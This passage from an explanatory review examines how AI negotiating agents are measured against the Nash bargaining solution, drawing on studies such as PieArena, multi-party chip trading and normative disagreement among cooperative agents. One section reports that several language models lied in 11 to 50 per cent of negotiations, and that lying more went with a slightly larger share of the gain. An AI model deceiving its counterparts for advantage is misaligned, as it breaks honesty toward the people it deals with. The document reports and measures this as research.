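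The results on human data are less convincing. Singh and colleagues say that their method does not need to know the frontier, but after each nudge it moves any point outside a quarter circle of radius 1 back to the edge. Their figures for the guided model imply that the best possible product averaged 0.50 in both human collections, which is the value for that quarter circle when both fallbacks are zero. Real divisions of objects have other frontiers. For example, if one player wants only the books and the other only the hats, both can get everything they want, so the best product is 1. The scores of 54 and 89 per cent therefore measure closeness to the best point on an assumed curve, and the utilities that the model produces may not correspond to any actual division of the objects.

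The researchers chose the strength and timing of the guidance using results on the test problems, which probably inflates the final scores. They attribute the near-zero scores on the camping-supplies dataset to people's cautious bargaining. But the same imitation methods scored above 60 per cent on the other human dataset, so how the researchers scaled the camping utilities may be partly responsible.

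### Distance to the Nash solution

When researchers know both parties' utilities, they can measure how far a deal lies from the Nash solution. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, define the Nash distance as the length of the straight line between the two points,

√[(u₁ − u₁*)² + (u₂ − u₂*)²],

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities from the deal and u₁* and u₂* are those at the Nash solution. They set both disagreement utilities to zero.

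A single measure of distance from the Nash solution combines waste with departures from the solution's split. In one example, A and B divide one unit of money, and their Nash solution gives A two thirds.

| Deal | A's utility | B's utility | Nash distance | Nash product, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0 | 100 |
| A gets three quarters, B one quarter | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.114 | 97 |
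| Both get 13% less utility than at the Nash solution | 0.581 | 0.503 | 0.114 | 76 |

The second deal wastes none of the money and the third wastes a sixth of it, but they are equally far from the Nash solution.

The distance from the Nash solution also depends on the units of utility, although the solution itself does not. If one deal gives B 0.10 less utility than the Nash solution and another gives A 0.12 less, the first is closer. Doubling all of B's utility values makes the second closer without changing anyone's preferences. Researchers usually avoid this ambiguity by scaling each party's utility from 0 to 1, but that is only a convention. Averaging the distance over completed deals also leaves out negotiations that failed.

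The Nash product as a percentage of its maximum does not depend on units, but it falls only slightly when shares are moderately unequal. If two parties with linear utility split a sum 60–40, the product is still 96 per cent of the maximum. If they share equally but waste a tenth of the sum, it drops to 81 per cent. It is better to report waste and shares separately.

An experiment by Keskin and colleagues shows that the Nash distance alone may not reveal one side's gain. Sixty-six people negotiated with a humanoid robot that read their facial expressions and adjusted its demands. The robot used a fixed model of expressions in one session and kept adapting to the person's face in another. The adaptive robot earned significantly more and drew more concessions, but neither the person's utility nor the Nash distance changed significantly.

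Averages across parties can hide even more, because they don't show how unequally the parties are served. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) made this point in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, which covers algorithms that search for plans acceptable to several decision-makers, such as a drone's operator and its regulator. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but the product is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. They therefore score an algorithm by the product of how well it serves each party, with a penalty for plans that ask too large a concession of anyone.

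### Do language models reach agreement?

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested language-model negotiators on scenarios from a business school's negotiation courses. They collected over 25,000 negotiations between 13 models and 167 sessions involving trained students. Each side knows only its own payoffs and what it would get by walking away, and the two sides have up to six rounds of messages. The researchers measured the total gain over the walk-away payoffs and each side's share of it. When payoffs are in money and both sides value money linearly, the Nash solution maximizes the total gain and splits it equally.

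In negotiations between different models, deal rates ranged from 78.9 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5 per cent for Grok-4.1-Fast, with GPT-5 at 96.1 per cent. Students negotiating with GPT-5 reached a deal about 92 per cent of the time. All of these scenarios allowed a deal that benefited both sides, so whenever the two sides failed to agree, they lost the whole gain.

A high deal rate can be misleading, because some of the deals may be worse than walking away. ERNIE-4.5 agreed to such deals in 5 per cent of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 did so in 2 to 2.5 per cent. Most of the other models almost never did. The researchers had already excluded models that couldn't walk away from a test case with no acceptable deal, so a wider selection of models would probably have done worse.

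Formal rules can prevent some negotiation failures. Agent2Agent, a standard that Google announced in 2025, lets one company's agent find another's and negotiate with it, but it doesn't make the negotiation efficient or fair. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) added the rules of alternating offers to Agent2Agent messages, and a program that checks each message before the other agent receives it. They tested two language models in 30 trials per condition. In free conversation, one model reached agreement in 29 trials and the other in 28, while under the structured rules both always agreed. The checks also made the outcomes less variable. Three agents that had to share goods fairly succeeded in only 4.2 per cent of trials, which the researchers report as a failed experiment.

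### How much do the deals waste?

In one of the PieArena scenarios, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. They can increase the total value of the deal by trading concessions on terms that matter more to one side than to the other, as Bill and Jack did with their toys. Zhu and colleagues had two copies of each model negotiate, with and without extra prompts to track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

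| Negotiators | Share of the largest total | With planning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 87% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% |
| Grok-3 | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the students even without help from the prompts. The prompts helped weaker models most, and no model that received them did significantly worse than the students. GPT-5 thus came close to one part of the Nash solution, the absence of waste, when it faced a copy of itself. The comparison included only 23 pairs of students, all from one school.

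Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found more waste in a harder game with older models. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for each of the other colours. If blue is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and the first gives the second a blue chip for a green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40. The players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all.

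The researchers recruited 216 people and gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian program that updates its estimates of the other players' values after each response. They compared the players' total gain with the largest total possible without leaving anyone worse off. With three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of this maximum and GPT-4o 62 per cent. The Bayesian program achieved 74 to 80 per cent, depending on the number of colours, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than people.

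Private values make some waste unavoidable, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for a buyer and a seller, so no group can be expected to reach 100 per cent of the bound. Reaching the bound would also not mean reaching the Nash solution, because nearly all the gains could go to one player.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals through different behaviour. GPT-4o made cautious offers that left a lot for the others, who usually accepted. People made offers closer to an equal division of the gains and were refused more often, while the Bayesian program asked for most of the gain and often failed to get it. Qian and colleagues never had the three kinds of player negotiate with each other. A negotiator's generosity does no harm to a group of its own copies, but a generous negotiator might gain little against the Bayesian program.

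### Who gets the larger share?

Nash's symmetry axiom assumes that both parties bargain equally well, which may not hold when companies and consumers use different models. In one PieArena scenario, students sold a property to GPT-5, and only the price was negotiable. GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the joint gain on average over 68 sessions. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so its skill is hard to separate from any advantage of that role.

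A model's role can greatly affect the share it wins. Zhu and colleagues estimated a skill score for each model from the shares it won against the others, adjusting for its role and for who spoke first. When a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a price, they estimate that one role would get about 62 per cent against an equally skilled opponent. The speaker who opened got about 46 per cent, other things being equal. Opening is an advantage in Rubinstein's game, where both sides know each other's utilities. When they don't, as here, an opening offer may reveal how far a party is prepared to go.

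In a job negotiation with randomly assigned roles, students who had just received targeted coaching took 53.8 per cent against GPT-5 with planning prompts, which was not significantly different from an equal split over 40 sessions. GPT-5's advantage over people is therefore clearest in the scenario where it always played the same role.

When models divide a fixed sum of money, their skill scores amount to the weights of a weighted Nash solution. A model whose score is 0.4 higher than another's has an expected share of about 60 per cent, as it would with a weight of 0.6. The scores don't explain why one model gets more than another.

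Dishonesty may be part of the explanation. The researchers used other language models to count the lies in each transcript, and checked those models' judgements against people's. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40 per cent, GPT-5.2 of 34 per cent and Grok-4 of 11 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 23 per cent of cases when there were several terms to negotiate and in 50 per cent when there was only a price. Negotiators that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the gain. A difference of one standard deviation in lying went with an extra 1.9 percentage points.

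### Estimates and false reports

Companies could have their agents calculate the Nash solution instead of haggling, which would prevent a stronger negotiator from taking more. The parties would then compete over the inputs. The method of Singh and colleagues requires someone to supply the fallbacks and priorities, and its output is only as fair as those numbers. Suppose the feasible set is again a quarter circle and both fallbacks are really 0.1, so each party should get 0.71. If the first party claims a fallback of 0.4, its utility rises to 0.79 and the other's falls to 0.61. If both exaggerate enough, no agreement will seem worthwhile.

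An agent that estimates these numbers itself doesn't have to trust the other side, but its estimates can be wrong. The Diplomacy agents could simulate the game because they knew its rules and had networks trained to judge positions. No such simulator exists for most business deals. Some language models could not evaluate deals reliably even with the payoff rules. GPT-4.1 calculated its own payoff correctly in only 5.4 per cent of PieArena negotiations, compared with 99.6 per cent for GPT-5 and 100 per cent for GPT-5.2.

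Rules that reward honesty help only if agents respond to them, and a designer can't assume that a language model will. Albayaydh and Zhao also tested their two models in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy is to bid exactly what the object is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, and the other did so in only one. The second model's bids were still close to its true values, and the object always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the deviations did no visible harm.

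### When reasonable agents follow different rules

Even honest and well-informed agents can fail to cooperate if their owners have chosen different principles for dividing the gains. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem using a variant of a game in which two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

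| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that maximises the sum of the payoffs chooses Bach, and one that prioritises the worse-off player chooses Stravinsky. The Nash solution is to toss a coin, which works only if both players agree to follow the same toss. Each rule is defensible, but if an agent that always chooses Bach plays one that always chooses Stravinsky, both get nothing every round.

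The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. One of their algorithms learns to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and punishes partners who cheat. Another accounts for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. In two games with a single obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs cooperated well. In the concert game and a game about collecting coins, they did somewhat worse when they favoured the same measure of welfare and much worse when they favoured different ones. In the coin game, an agent sometimes mistook its partner's pursuit of a different measure for cheating and punished it. The explicit measures in the experiment were the sum of the agents' payoffs and a measure that penalises inequality, so it did not test the Nash solution itself.

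The proposed remedy is an agent with a list of acceptable principles. If its partner seems to be following a different principle from its own, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the principles on its list. Such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principles in common.

But an inflexible player can exploit a flexible one. Suppose both players accept either concert and keep picking at random until they match. They will settle on each concert half the time, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, the same as at the Nash solution. If player 2 accepts only Stravinsky, a flexible player 1 will end up there too, which raises player 2's payoff from 1.5 to 2 and lowers player 1's from 3 to 2. Each owner therefore has a reason to deploy an inflexible agent, but if both do, they get nothing.

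Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might discuss which axioms a solution should satisfy. Their agents knew each other's payoffs, which made it easier to tell whether another agent was following a different principle or just being selfish. Companies could also agree on a principle before they deploy their agents, like the engineers that Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagined. But in the concert game, player 1's owner would argue for the largest sum and player 2's owner for equality.
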